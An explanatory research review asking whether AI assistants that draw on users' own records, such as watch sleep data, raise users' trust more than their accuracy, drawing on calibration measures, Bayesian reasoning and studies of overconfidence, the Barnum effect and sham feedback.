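# Does grounding AI answers in a user's own data raise trust more than accuracy?

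## What it means for trust to rise more than accuracy

AI assistants can now answer questions using the asker's own records. Someone who wears a smartwatch to bed, for example, can link its sleep records to ChatGPT and ask whether they have slept worse since changing jobs. ChatGPT can then compare the nights before and after the change and reply with figures, whereas without the records it could only describe what tends to happen to people who change jobs. The answer based on the records may well be more accurate. It may also be more convincing, but trust and accuracy need not rise by the same amount. If the assistant mistakes three bad nights for a trend, the user's own numbers could make a wrong answer easier to believe. The question is whether using people's own data raises their belief in the answers more than it raises the share of answers that are correct.

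Personal grounding means producing an answer from data about the particular user. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, the help page for the feature in the sleep example, describes most forms of it. ChatGPT can get sensor records from a watch through Apple Health or Health Connect, which store readings from wearables and fitness apps. Users in the United States can add medical records from their hospital. They can also keep a profile of their current conditions, medications and family history. If memory is on, ChatGPT can also draw on stored text or summaries from earlier chats, which is called memory-based personalization. In OpenAI's example, a user mentions wanting better sleep because of an early work schedule, and ChatGPT can take that goal into account when sleep comes up again.

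Files and messages usually come in by retrieval, in which the system searches a store of records and gives the passages it finds to the model before the model answers. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), a Google vice president, describes asking Gemini, Google's assistant, for the family minivan's license plate number at a tire shop. Gemini read the number off a stored photo. A plate number is easy to check, but inferences are harder. Woodward warns that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to conclude that a user loves golf, when the user only goes there for a son who plays. Watch data require arithmetic as well as inference, since summarizing a month's sleep means averaging irregular readings, and *The anatomy of a personal health agent* describes language models' numerical reasoning over such series as still unreliable.

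Products tend to bundle three things that could each affect belief: using the data, saying that the data were used, and showing where an answer came from. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, tells users who connect their data that "your responses are grounded in your own health information". PPC Land's *Google's AI now shows which of your apps it reads* describes how Google shows sources, with small Gmail and Photos icons beside text drawn from a user's apps. Tapping an icon leads to the underlying email or picture. A provenance cue is anything on screen that tells the user where an answer came from, such as an icon, a quoted record or the words "based on your data".

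The three do not always occur together. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* notes that the sources listed under a response may not include every factor that shaped it, so the assistant can use personal data without showing them. Conversely, ChatGPT draws on connected health data only when they seem relevant, so a user who has linked a watch could mistake a generic answer for a personal one. Sham feedback is generic or random feedback presented as the product of a person's data. Even when a response shows a source, the model may not have used it. Whether it did is a question of citation faithfulness, which is separate from whether the source supports the claim.

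### Belief, trust and reliance

Perceived accuracy is how likely a user thinks an answer is to be correct, expressed as a probability or a rating. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call it "human confidence" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, and measured it by asking people how likely a model's answer was to be right.

Trust is the user's broader attitude that they can depend on the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked participants after every problem to rate how much they trusted the AI to help with the task, on a scale from 0 to 10. This kind of rating covers the assistant as a whole. Someone can trust ChatGPT in general and still doubt its interpretation of their data from last Tuesday night.

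Reliance is what the user does with the answer, either following or rejecting it. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Counting how often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of either because it cannot separate people who followed the advice from people who already thought the same, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Srinivasan and Thomason avoided this problem by having participants answer alone first. They then looked only at cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, and defined overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to.

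In that study, doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more, accepting 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But trust and reliance don't always move together. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's circumstances and values, the share who reconsidered their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in trust or perceived correctness. Personal grounding may therefore still have changed people's behavior even when their trust scores stay flat.

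Two further measures compare perceived accuracy with actual accuracy. The calibration gap is mean perceived accuracy minus the share of answers that are correct. It is positive when users overestimate the assistant and negative when they underestimate it. (Steyvers and colleagues use the same name for the difference between people's confidence and the model's own.) A common alternative, expected calibration error, sorts the estimates into bins by confidence and averages the distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of estimates in it. This average leaves out the direction of the error, so on its own it doesn't show whether users believe the assistant too much or too little.

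Discrimination is how well users' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual statistic is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) makes the same distinction for models, between estimating the average error rate and identifying which answers are wrong.

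Good calibration on average does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 74 of 100 answers right. A user who gives every answer a 74% chance of being right has a calibration gap of zero but can't tell which 26 to reject. Another user, who gives the correct answers 100% and the wrong ones 0%, has the same gap and can reject all 26 errors.

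### The excess trust gain

Let P stand for perceived accuracy and A for actual accuracy, with 1 marking answers with personal grounding and 0 answers without it. Then:

excess trust gain = (P1 − P0) − (A1 − A0)

The first bracket is how much personal grounding raises belief, and the second is how much it raises correctness. Rearranging the terms gives (P1 − A1) − (P0 − A0), so the excess trust gain is the calibration gap with personal grounding minus the gap without it. It measures how much the gap changes but not how large it was to begin with. Two invented examples show why the initial size matters.

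| | First invented example | Second invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 70% to 74% | 70% to 74% |
| Perceived accuracy | 72% to 85% | 60% to 75% |
| Rise in perceived accuracy | 13 points | 15 points |
| Rise in actual accuracy | 4 points | 4 points |
| Excess trust gain | 9 points | 11 points |
| Calibration gap | +2 to +11 | −10 to +1 |

In the first example, users start with a nearly accurate view of the assistant and end up overestimating it by 11 points. In the second, the excess is larger, but users finish closer to the truth because they had been underestimating the assistant and personal grounding corrected most of that. Whether an excess gain is harmful therefore depends on where users started. A positive excess brings average belief closer to average accuracy only if users began by underestimating the assistant by more than half the excess. With a starting gap of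 −10 points, a positive excess improves calibration if it is below 20 points and worsens it if it is above 20.

Worse calibration also doesn't necessarily leave users worse off. Suppose that people in the first example follow answers as often as they believe them and cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Out of 100 questions, they would follow about 22 wrong answers with or without personal grounding, because grounding reduces the assistant's errors but people accept a larger share of them. With grounding, they would follow about 63 correct answers instead of 50. That looks like an improvement for questions about bedtimes, but it might not be for questions about medication, especially if higher confidence stops people from checking with a doctor.

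### What an ideal study would measure

According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. Studying personal grounding requires more, because grounding can change both the quality of an answer and its appearance. An ideal study would randomly vary whether the assistant uses the participant's data, whether it says so, and whether it shows the records. If two groups see the same answer but only one sees the words "based on your data", any difference in perceived accuracy goes beyond what actual accuracy can explain. If the assistant uses the data without saying so, researchers can measure how much the answer's quality alone affects belief in it. Some combinations would involve sham feedback, so the researchers would have to tell participants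 afterwards.

Choosing questions for this comparison is difficult. *Transforming Wearable Data into Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) separates objective questions, such as the average minutes of deep sleep over the past 14 days, from open-ended ones, such as how to get fitter. Researchers can check answers to objective questions, but an assistant without the user's records cannot attempt many of them, which makes the comparison lopsided. Open-ended questions allow several good answers. The most useful questions are probably between these two types. For instance, an assistant could guess from general knowledge whether a user sleeps longer on days with more steps, and the user's records would show whether the guess was right.

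Participants would give their own answer first, then see the assistant's, state the probability that it is correct, and make a final choice. The researchers would score every answer and report all four terms of the formula, along with discrimination and overreliance. They would also ask how personal each answer felt, since people can misjudge how personalized an answer is. They could follow *PRISM-X* (2026), which had participants choose the response they preferred and, separately, the one that felt most personalized.

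Most studies measure either trust or accuracy, but not both. Merrill and colleagues found that their system correctly answered over 84% of objective questions, but the wearable records were synthetic, so they had no owner who could report how much they believed the answers. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compares the accuracy of nine models with and without a description of the user, but doesn't measure whether anyone believed them. Other studies address trust but have no correct answers to check against. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people through five days of relationship advice, which has no answer key. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose stocks with no single correct ranking, which suits a study of influence but leaves accuracy undefined.

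Research on AI advice in general sometimes measures both how accurate people think an AI is and how accurate it actually is. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes this comparison for skin cancer detection, but it does not test personal grounding. Such work is still fairly scarce. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) started from 729 search results and kept 22 papers that met their criteria, which included peer review and an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Estimating how much more personal grounding raises trust than accuracy will therefore often require combining perceived accuracy from one study with measured accuracy from another, even though the users, questions and models differ.

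## Theories of why personal data might raise trust, with and without good reason

Some questions, such as the license plate number of a user's minivan or their average bedtime last month, require the user's records. It is reasonable for the user to trust the assistant more on these questions once it has the records.

Other questions are ones the assistant could attempt either way, such as whether afternoon coffee is hurting someone's sleep. The user sees an answer with the words "based on your data" and has to decide how much those words are worth. Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of new evidence, shows how to do this. The value of a provenance cue depends on how much more often it appears with right answers than with wrong ones:

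odds of being right, given the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue ÷ share of wrong answers with the cue)

Suppose an assistant gets 700 of 1,000 answers right, and the words appear in 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. The words then appear in 630 right answers and 240 wrong ones, so seeing them should raise a user's belief that an answer is right from 70% to about 72%. If the words appeared at the same rate in right and wrong answers, seeing them should not raise that belief. To justify a belief of 85%, the words would have to appear in right answers at about 2.4 times the rate they appear in wrong ones.

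By the same numbers, only 70 of the 130 answers without the words are right, or 54%. So a user who gives the labeled answers two extra points should take 16 points off the unlabeled ones.

In real products, wrong answers may be about as likely as correct ones to carry a cue that the assistant used personal records. The assistant can show the cue because it used the records, whether or not it used them well. If Gemini wrongly concluded from photos that a user loves golf, that answer could carry the same icon as one giving a correct license plate number.

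This calculation holds the assistant's overall accuracy fixed. If connecting the records also raises the share of right answers from 70% to 74%, a user who knows about the connection should believe the answers four points more on average. But users usually have to guess these rates. Someone who thinks the words appear with only 40% of wrong answers, when the true figure is 80%, would reason soundly to a belief of 84%, which is 12 points too high. An excess trust gain therefore doesn't prove that users are irrational, and telling them the real error rates might remove it. The psychological theories below suggest why it might persist.

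### More information, more confidence

People may treat the amount of information behind a judgment as a sign that the judgment is right. The classic evidence is a 1965 experiment by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, reported in *Overconfidence in case-study judgments* (reprinted as Oskamp, 1982). The paper starts from the observation that psychologists grow much more confident about a client as they get more case material. The experiment tested whether their accuracy grows to match.

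According to Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, the 32 judges were eight clinical psychologists, 18 psychology graduate students and six undergraduates. They read about "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old man with a history of "adolescent maladjustment", in four stages. After each stage they answered the same 25 questions about Kidd and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The questions had known answers, but the judges had to infer them from their general impression of Kidd's personality. Each question offered five options, so guessing would have produced a score of 20%.

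| Material read so far | Accuracy | Confidence | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidd's current job and background | 26% | 33% | +7 |
| Plus childhood to age 12 | 23% | 39% | +16 |
| Plus high school and college | 28% | 46% | +18 |
| Plus army service and later life | 28% | 53% | +25 |

The judges' confidence rose by 20 points, while their accuracy rose by two. By the last stage, more than 90% of them were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

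Paul Slovic, another psychologist, found much the same among experts at predicting horse races, and reported it in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. The fullest account is in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter of Richards Heuer's book for intelligence analysts. Eight experienced handicappers looked at a list of 88 facts about a horse's record, such as the weight it would carry and the days since its last race. Each chose the five facts he would most want, then the best 10, 20 and 40. Using each set of facts in turn, they predicted the top five finishers in 40 real but disguised races.

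On average, the extra facts did not make the handicappers more accurate. Three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same, but all eight became more confident. *Additional information*, a chapter of an online text on decision making, reports that accuracy stayed at 17% while confidence rose from 19% to over 30%. An extract from Slovic's talk in Big Al's *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020) reports that when the handicappers judged races a second time, they contradicted their earlier rankings more often when they had more information.

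Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) offer a possible explanation in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*. In three studies, they found that as people received more relevant information, their confidence rose more than their accuracy. They suggest that people don't account for the limits on how much information they can use well.

Familiar information can even make judgments less accurate. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score, and told half of them the teams' names as well. Knowing the names made fans more confident but made participants less accurate, partly because people bet on familiar teams against the statistics. Familiar names from a user's own records, such as their employer or gym, could conceivably have a similar effect when an assistant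 mentions them.

This evidence bears only indirectly on personal grounding. Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers read the information themselves and rated their own conclusions about a stranger or a horse, whereas an assistant's user rates the assistant's conclusion, often without seeing most of the records. The tasks were also very hard. Plous cites research on two-option questions in which overconfidence was greatest when accuracy was near chance and shrank as accuracy rose toward 80%. An assistant that is right 70% of the time may therefore produce a much smaller gap between confidence and accuracy than Oskamp's 25 points.

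Later evidence on clinicians is somewhat more favorable. Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians judging mental health or psychological questions. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15, with a confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.24. This link is positive but weak, though stronger than scholars had assumed. The true correlation may be higher, because small studies with weak or negative results appear to have been more likely to be published. The link was weakest in studies with repeated judgments, and Oskamp's judges answered the same questions four times.

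However, a correlation does not measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. In an example from Plous, someone is right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time when 70%, 80% and 90% confident. The correlation is perfect, yet this person is always overconfident by 20 points. Miller and colleagues' result is closer to a test of discrimination, and it does not show what happens when the same clinician receives more information, so Oskamp's main finding could still hold.

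*Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a newer review by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung, is less encouraging. It examined 77 studies of diagnosis, mostly of physical illness, and found little evidence that clinicians' confidence matched their accuracy. Some studies reported overconfidence and others underconfidence. The review also notes that confidence in general depends partly on how much evidence people have considered, regardless of its quality.

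The best counterexample to Oskamp is *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017), which followed 2,860 people who predicted world events over three years. Between the first month and the last, confidence rose from 59.0% to 76.4% and accuracy from 57.0% to 76.1%. The questions changed, but confidence and accuracy also rose together on individual questions as the deadline approached, though a small gap remained. These forecasters had unusual advantages, since they received regular scores and some had training in probability. In a smaller experiment, *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, overconfidence fell with more information, as people gave wider ranges and made better predictions.

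So accuracy sometimes rises with confidence, and Heuer's chapter in the CIA book gives a plausible explanation of when. More detail on factors an analyst has already considered, or facts about factors that hardly matter, raises confidence but does little to improve accuracy. Accuracy improves when the analyst gets a better value for a key factor or better understands how the factors fit together. For someone asking about poor sleep, another hundred nights of watch data might add little, whereas the date they started a new medication could change the answer.

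### Surface cues and rules of thumb

Users often do not read an answer closely enough to weigh the information in it. The Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion from social psychology, distinguishes two ways a message can change someone's mind, which Sundar (2008) summarizes in *The MAIN Model*. People either put effort into evaluating the content (the central route) or go by something superficial, such as an attractive source (the peripheral route). A related theory adds that people remember ready-made rules, such as "length implies strength", that they can apply at a glance. Users might therefore accept a reply that mentions their job, dog and last workout simply because it looks familiar and attentive.

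The model doesn't lead to a simple prediction about personal data, though. Peripheral cues should matter most to people who care little about the subject. In 2008, Sundar gave the example of young people with little interest in a political issue, who might find a podcast about it more credible because the format was new. But most people care about their own health or money, and a mention of their records could remind them of the stakes and make them read more carefully. That would make good answers more credible and bad ones less so.

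Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, showed 238 people fictitious predictions about their future investing. Participants' cognitive style, meaning how far they tended toward reflective rather than intuitive thinking, had no significant effect on whether they believed the predictions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that careful thinkers are less swayed by surface cues, because a person's usual style of thinking may differ from the effort they put into one message.

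Sundar's own theory concerns the interface. A feature of a website or device provides a cue, the cue triggers a rule of thumb, or heuristic, and the heuristic shapes the user's judgment of quality and credibility. An invitation to chat with a service agent, for instance, might lead someone to think that the service is good and so the information must be good too. Three of Sundar's heuristics seem relevant to personal grounding:

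- Tailoring and "own-ness": a system that responds to the individual can make its content seem custom-made.
- The machine heuristic: people assume that a machine is objective. In an experiment that Sundar describes, participants rated identical news stories as higher in quality when they thought a computer had chosen them than when they thought news editors had.
- The authority heuristic: people believe official sources. An assistant that cites the user's hospital record might benefit from this even if it misread the record.

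A personal connection does not always make people rate something more highly. In the news experiment, participants liked the stories more, and rated them as better, when they thought other users had chosen them than when they thought they had made the choice themselves.

Relying on a heuristic can be reasonable. Sundar describes heuristics as generalizations that people refine with experience, and in Bayesian terms they are rough estimates of how informative a cue is. A doctor who has read the patient's file probably gives better advice than one who hasn't, but people can go wrong if they apply the same estimate to an assistant for which it doesn't hold. A more serious weakness of the theory is that almost any result could fit it unless researchers commit to a prediction beforehand, because Sundar allows that the same feature can trigger favorable heuristics in one situation and unfavorable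 ones in another.

### Why personal data might lower trust

Personal data could also put people off. Sundar's unfavorable heuristics include intrusiveness. Pop-ups interrupt people uninvited, and this can lower their opinion of the content. An assistant that brings up a fertility appointment while helping to plan dinner might provoke a similar reaction, though this is an extrapolation from pop-ups. Trials of personalized assistants are better evidence, and several found no rise in trust.

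Users may resist an answer they believe, because a remark can be unsettling when it is correct. They might then rate the assistant as less trustworthy, or disconnect their data, while still thinking the answer was probably right. Researchers who measured only trust could mistake this discomfort for doubt about the answer's accuracy.

The second reason to expect less trust is that users know a lot about their own lives. The parent with hundreds of golf course photos can immediately reject the claim that they love golf, but might not notice an equally bad error about cholesterol. Personal grounding could therefore improve discrimination by making some wrong answers easier to recognize. Over time, it could also give users regular feedback on how often the assistant is wrong. Plous notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback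 on their judgments, show little or no overconfidence.

This protection is likely to be patchy. People know where they went on Saturday, but not how many minutes of deep sleep they got or whether coffee reduced it. They can also misjudge descriptions of themselves. In the Barnum effect, people often accept vague, general statements as accurate accounts of their own personality.

Correct details could make a wrong conclusion more convincing. For example, an assistant might get the user's bedtime right but blame the wrong cause for their tiredness. The user can confirm the bedtime, and may trust the explanation more as a result. But if the assistant gets bedtimes right just as often when its explanations are wrong as when they are right, then by Bayes' rule a correct bedtime is not evidence for the explanation.

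### Telling the theories apart

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Belief rises only as far as the cue separates right answers from wrong ones | Users who know the error rates still believe answers more when an uninformative cue appears |
| Amount of information | Belief rises with the number of records, useful or not | Irrelevant records add nothing to belief |
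| Elaboration Likelihood Model | Cues sway inattentive users most; attentive users respond to the quality of the answer | Attention makes no difference to either effect |
| Credibility heuristics | Belief rises when users notice signs of tailoring, measurement or authority | The same answer gets the same belief with and without those signs |
| Resistance | Trust falls when the assistant uses data that the user did not expect it to use | Expected and unexpected data have the same effect |
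| Self-knowledge | Users catch more errors about facts they can check from memory | Users miss these errors as often as others |

A study that only compares average trust with and without personal data cannot separate most of these theories. Researchers need to vary the cue separately from the answer. They also need to include wrong answers, because the self-knowledge theory and the careful-reading half of the Elaboration Likelihood Model both predict that personal data will lower belief in wrong answers and raise it in good ones. An unchanged average is also ambiguous, since the mean may not move if a mention of last night's heart rate impresses half the users and unsettles the other half.

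## Experiments in which the personal feedback was fake

When people link their records to an assistant, its answers may improve at the same time as they start to look more personal. Sham feedback separates these two changes because participants' data has no influence on the text they receive. If they believe the text, the reason cannot be that their data improved it.

In the cleanest version, as in the ideal study, researchers give two randomly chosen groups the same text and tell only one group that it is personal. If that group believes the text more, the difference counts as excess trust gain. Many well-known sham experiments, including the one that started the field, lack this comparison.

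### Forer's identical profiles

In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer published an experiment with 39 students from an introductory psychology class. The students filled in a questionnaire, and a week later each received a personality description supposedly based on their answers. All 39 descriptions were the same, and most of the text came from a newsstand astrology book. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reports that the students gave the descriptions an average accuracy rating of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. Only five students rated theirs below 4, and none below 2.

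This is the Barnum effect, named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, who liked to have a little something for everybody. Typical Barnum profiles flatter the reader or mention something common in the reader's group, such as students finding it hard to study. Others include opposite traits, as in "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times".

Generic statements are often true, so a high rating for such a profile is not simply an error. Startup (1984) reports in a doctoral thesis on astrology that, on average, 77% of Forer's students marked each of the 13 statements in the profile as true. If the statements do fit 77% of people, someone who gives each one a 77% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated. Dickson and Kelly similarly doubt that many people would accept a specific false statement, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey.

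People make a mistake if they then treat the good fit as evidence that the test works. Suppose that statements from a working test fit 85% of the time and generic ones fit 80%. By Bayes' rule, one statement that fits should raise someone's confidence in the test from 50% to about 52%. Forer warned for this reason that a feeling of accuracy cannot validate a test, but people seem to use it that way. In a 1974 experiment by Hinrichsen and Bradley, participants thought more highly of personality tests after receiving a Barnum profile, whether or not they had started out skeptical.

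The same thing could happen with an AI assistant. It might tell a user with a linked watch that their bedtime drifts later at weekends. This is probably true, and the user would be right to believe it. But the assistant could have guessed this without the watch, so the remark is weak evidence that it reads sleep data well.

### The same text with and without the personal claim

Forer told every student that the profile was personal to them, so his experiment cannot show how much that claim affected their ratings. Snyder and Larson tested this in 1972 by telling some participants that a generic profile was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. Those who thought the profile was for them rated it as a more accurate description of their personality.

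Dickson and Kelly list six later studies that replicated this result. Snyder was an author of five of the seven studies, counting the original, so they are not fully independent. Two other studies found no significant difference. In one, by Collins, Dmitruk and Ranney, the ratings still leaned toward the personal version. The other, by Hinrichsen and Bradley, used four personality tests, and the ratings leaned toward the personal version for three and the general version for the fourth. Dickson and Kelly criticize how that study matched and assigned its participants. On balance, the effect looks real for personality profiles, but a count of significant results is a poor guide to its size.

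An experiment Snyder published in 1974 gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Three groups rated the same generic profile, believing it came from astrology, but Snyder told each group something different about the birth data it was based on.

| What participants heard about the profile | Average accuracy rating |
|---|---|
| It was generally true of people | 3.24 |
| It used their year and month of birth | 3.76 |
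| It used their year, month and day of birth | 4.38 |

The averages come from a popular article, SciTechDaily's *The Barnum Effect* (2022), and deserve some caution. Startup describes the three groups and confirms that ratings rose steadily from one to the next, but does not give the averages. SciTechDaily adds that the group with the lowest ratings gave no birth information. If so, those participants differed from the others in what they disclosed as well as in what they were told.

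The step from month to exact day is more informative, because both groups thought the profile was personal. More exact data still added 0.62 points, although the text was the same. This may be a reasonable inference from a false premise, since someone who believes in astrology should expect a more exact birth date to produce a better horoscope. Users who overestimate how well an assistant can interpret sensor readings could make the same kind of mistake when they learn that it has read a year of them.

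But collecting more data from people does not always make them believe the result more. Merrens and Richards gave three groups a short, medium or long personality questionnaire, followed by a generic profile. Participants rated the profile's accuracy and depth highest after the short questionnaire, although Merrens and Richards had suspected that a longer one would seem more thorough. Oskamp's judges grew more confident as they read more, but they were reading the material themselves, whereas these participants only supplied information. The tedium of a long questionnaire may also have lowered the ratings.

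Participants also don't seem very particular about where a profile comes from. Collins and colleagues attributed a generic profile to a valid personality test for 16 people and to a satirical one for 13. The average ratings, 4.06 and 3.84, did not differ significantly, but with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Accurate but not unique

People may rate a profile as accurate without thinking it is specific to them. In 1977, Greene asked students whether a generic profile described them as unique people. They said it was accurate but not unique to them, and that it would fit their classmates equally well. Harris and Greene later compared a generic profile with participants' real results from a personality inventory and with the reverse of those results. Participants rated the generic profile as the most accurate of the three and the least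 individual.

This seems to conflict with studies in which people rated "their" profile as truer of themselves than of people in general. Dickson and Kelly suggest that the two kinds of study may measure different things, and that people might separate accuracy from uniqueness only when a question prompts them to. Few users of an AI assistant are asked such a question, so someone who reads that they sleep better on less stressful days may agree without considering whether the same sentence would fit everyone else.

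Greene's results also suggest that users may be able to tell a generic answer from a truly personal one even when they rate both equally accurate.

### Specific statements that were wrong

Barnum profiles are vague, whereas an assistant with access to personal records can be specific. An experiment by Dean, which Startup describes in detail, used specific statements. Dean showed 22 people pairs of opposite traits and marked the trait in each pair that their birth chart supposedly indicated. The marks followed the real chart for 11 people and a "reversed" chart for the other 11, which Dean had built to mean as close as possible to the opposite of the real one.

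People with real charts accepted 96% of the marked traits, and people with reversed charts accepted 97%. They accepted only 14% and 17% of the unmarked opposites, respectively. Different people accepted or rejected the same trait depending on whether their chart supposedly favored it, even though the astrologer had warned them to be skeptical. However, all the participants were already interested in astrology. Those with real charts had applied to buy a horoscope, and the others had answered an advertisement in an occult magazine. We shouldn't expect rates near 97% from people without that interest.

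In other experiments, people were better at telling real feedback from fake. Greene, Harris and Macon gave students their real personality results and a reversed version, and senior and graduate students could reliably pick out the real one. Sophomores could not in a small first sample, but they could in a second experiment. Students in that second experiment recognized their real aptitude test scores better than their real personality results, perhaps because they had years of grades to compare the scores with. Startup notes that the effects in this research were weak. The findings still suggest that self-knowledge protects people somewhat against false feedback, and more so where they have had clear feedback before.

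### Computers and AI as the supposed source

Early experiments offer little support for the idea that people believe a generic profile more when it seems to come from a computer, as they should if they assume that machines are objective, which Sundar calls the machine heuristic. Snyder and Larson presented some profiles as computer printouts and others in handwriting, and found only a slight, nonsignificant tendency to rate the printouts as more accurate. Baillargeon and Danis found no evidence that a computer's prestige made people accept unfavorable profiles more readily. Both studies are more than 40 years old, so people today may well respond differently.

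Warshaw and colleagues (2015) studied KnowMe, a program that inferred people's personality traits from their social media posts and described them in a short paragraph. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017), in *Dice in the Black Box*, report that users were quick to defer to the program. One said, "that's who the system says I am". Users could correct the description but hesitated to, even when they disagreed with it.

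KnowMe's feedback was real, in that it was based on an analysis of the posts. Some users may have been right to defer to it, since other people's impressions of someone's personality can be more accurate than their own. The study shows that people will defer to software on a subject they know well, but it doesn't show that they were wrong to do so.

Springer and colleagues removed this ambiguity with the "E-meter", a web page that supposedly measured how positive or negative a person's writing was. Participants wrote about three recent events that had affected them emotionally, and a gauge moved as they typed. The software moved the gauge randomly for each word longer than four letters, with a slight overall drift up or down.

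Participants gave the E-meter a median accuracy rating of 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing happy words and watching the gauge, and some still concluded that it worked. Others made excuses for it, including one who wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with." Three wrote as if the software could detect their real mood behind their words.

There were only 12 participants, far too few for a firm estimate. Four came from the researchers' own contacts, and after each of those four the researchers fixed whatever had bothered that person, which probably made later versions of the page more convincing. The gauge's drift would also have matched some people's moods by chance. No group saw the same gauge without the claim that it was reading their writing, so the result cannot show how much that claim mattered.

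Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, later built an E-meter that worked. They trained it on 6,249 short entries in which people described their day and rated their mood. Its predictions differed from people's own ratings by an average of about 16 points out of 100. The two studies tested the random and working versions separately, so they don't show how much real accuracy adds to belief. Giving some people the random version and others the working one, with the same description, would have measured this.

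Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, describe more fully the fictitious investment predictions in Lee's thesis. The 238 participants entered their birth details, took a short personality test and invested a virtual $10,000 over ten rounds of a game. They then read three generic predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI model, astrology and a personality analysis. Half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

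Favorable AI predictions had an estimated validity rating of 5.10 out of 7 for the statistical model's baseline participant, a woman with a bachelor's degree. Participants rated the astrology predictions 0.66 points lower and the personality predictions about the same as the AI ones. Much of the text was the same across the three sources, so the supposed method probably affected belief, although the opening sentences differed too.

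Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower for validity, which puts the baseline for an unfavorable AI prediction at 3.91, just below the neutral point of 4. Participants found the favorable predictions fairly convincing and were roughly neutral about the unfavorable ones, so the results don't show that people believe whatever an AI tells them about themselves. Flattery may not fully explain the difference. Participants might have had good reason to think of themselves as careful investors, in which case the favorable prediction fitted what they already knew.

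Participants also believed the predictions more than they trusted the source. The reliability items, on whether the source was reliable and whether participants trusted it, scored about 4.19, which was 0.91 points below validity. Measuring only trust would have made the predictions seem less convincing than they were.

Lee and colleagues told every participant that the predictions were personal. No group read them as general statements about investors, so the experiment cannot show whether the personal claim raised belief. People might give a 5.10 to any pleasant, plausible statement about how they handle money.

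There is little evidence on sham personalization in recommendation systems, though they would be a natural place to test it. Everyone in Lee and colleagues' game saw the same "customized" portfolio, but participants rated the predictions, not the portfolio. Springer and Whittaker mention an earlier study in which people were more satisfied with a news feed when they had controls that did nothing. That study concerns a feeling of control, and people can be satisfied with a feed without thinking it has judged their interests correctly.

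### Fake readings from the body

Fake feedback from a sensor is closer to what a health assistant does. In Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues' *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018), 63 people with insomnia wore a watch of the kind that estimates sleep from movement. When they got up the next morning, the watch gave them a randomly assigned good or bad score for their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed that they spent asleep.

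By evening, people given bad scores reported feeling less alert than people given good scores, by 0.79 standard deviations, and sleepier and more fatigued, by 0.55. These are fairly large differences for a single number on a watch to produce, especially since participants could also judge the night from their own experience. Yet the groups did not differ significantly on a computer test of vigilance. Massive Science, a popular science site, describes a similar result from 2005, when Semler and Harvey found that telling people with insomnia they had slept badly was enough to impair their day.

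This makes an assistant's accuracy hard to measure. If a watch wrongly reports a bad night's sleep and its owner then feels tired, the report will look correct both to the owner and to a researcher who checks it against the owner's diary. Similarly, in a 1974 astrology experiment, people who read that they were dominant and liked change later rated themselves higher on both traits than people who had read the opposite. Studies of personal grounding therefore need a measure of the truth that the feedback cannot influence, or one that researchers collect before giving the feedback.

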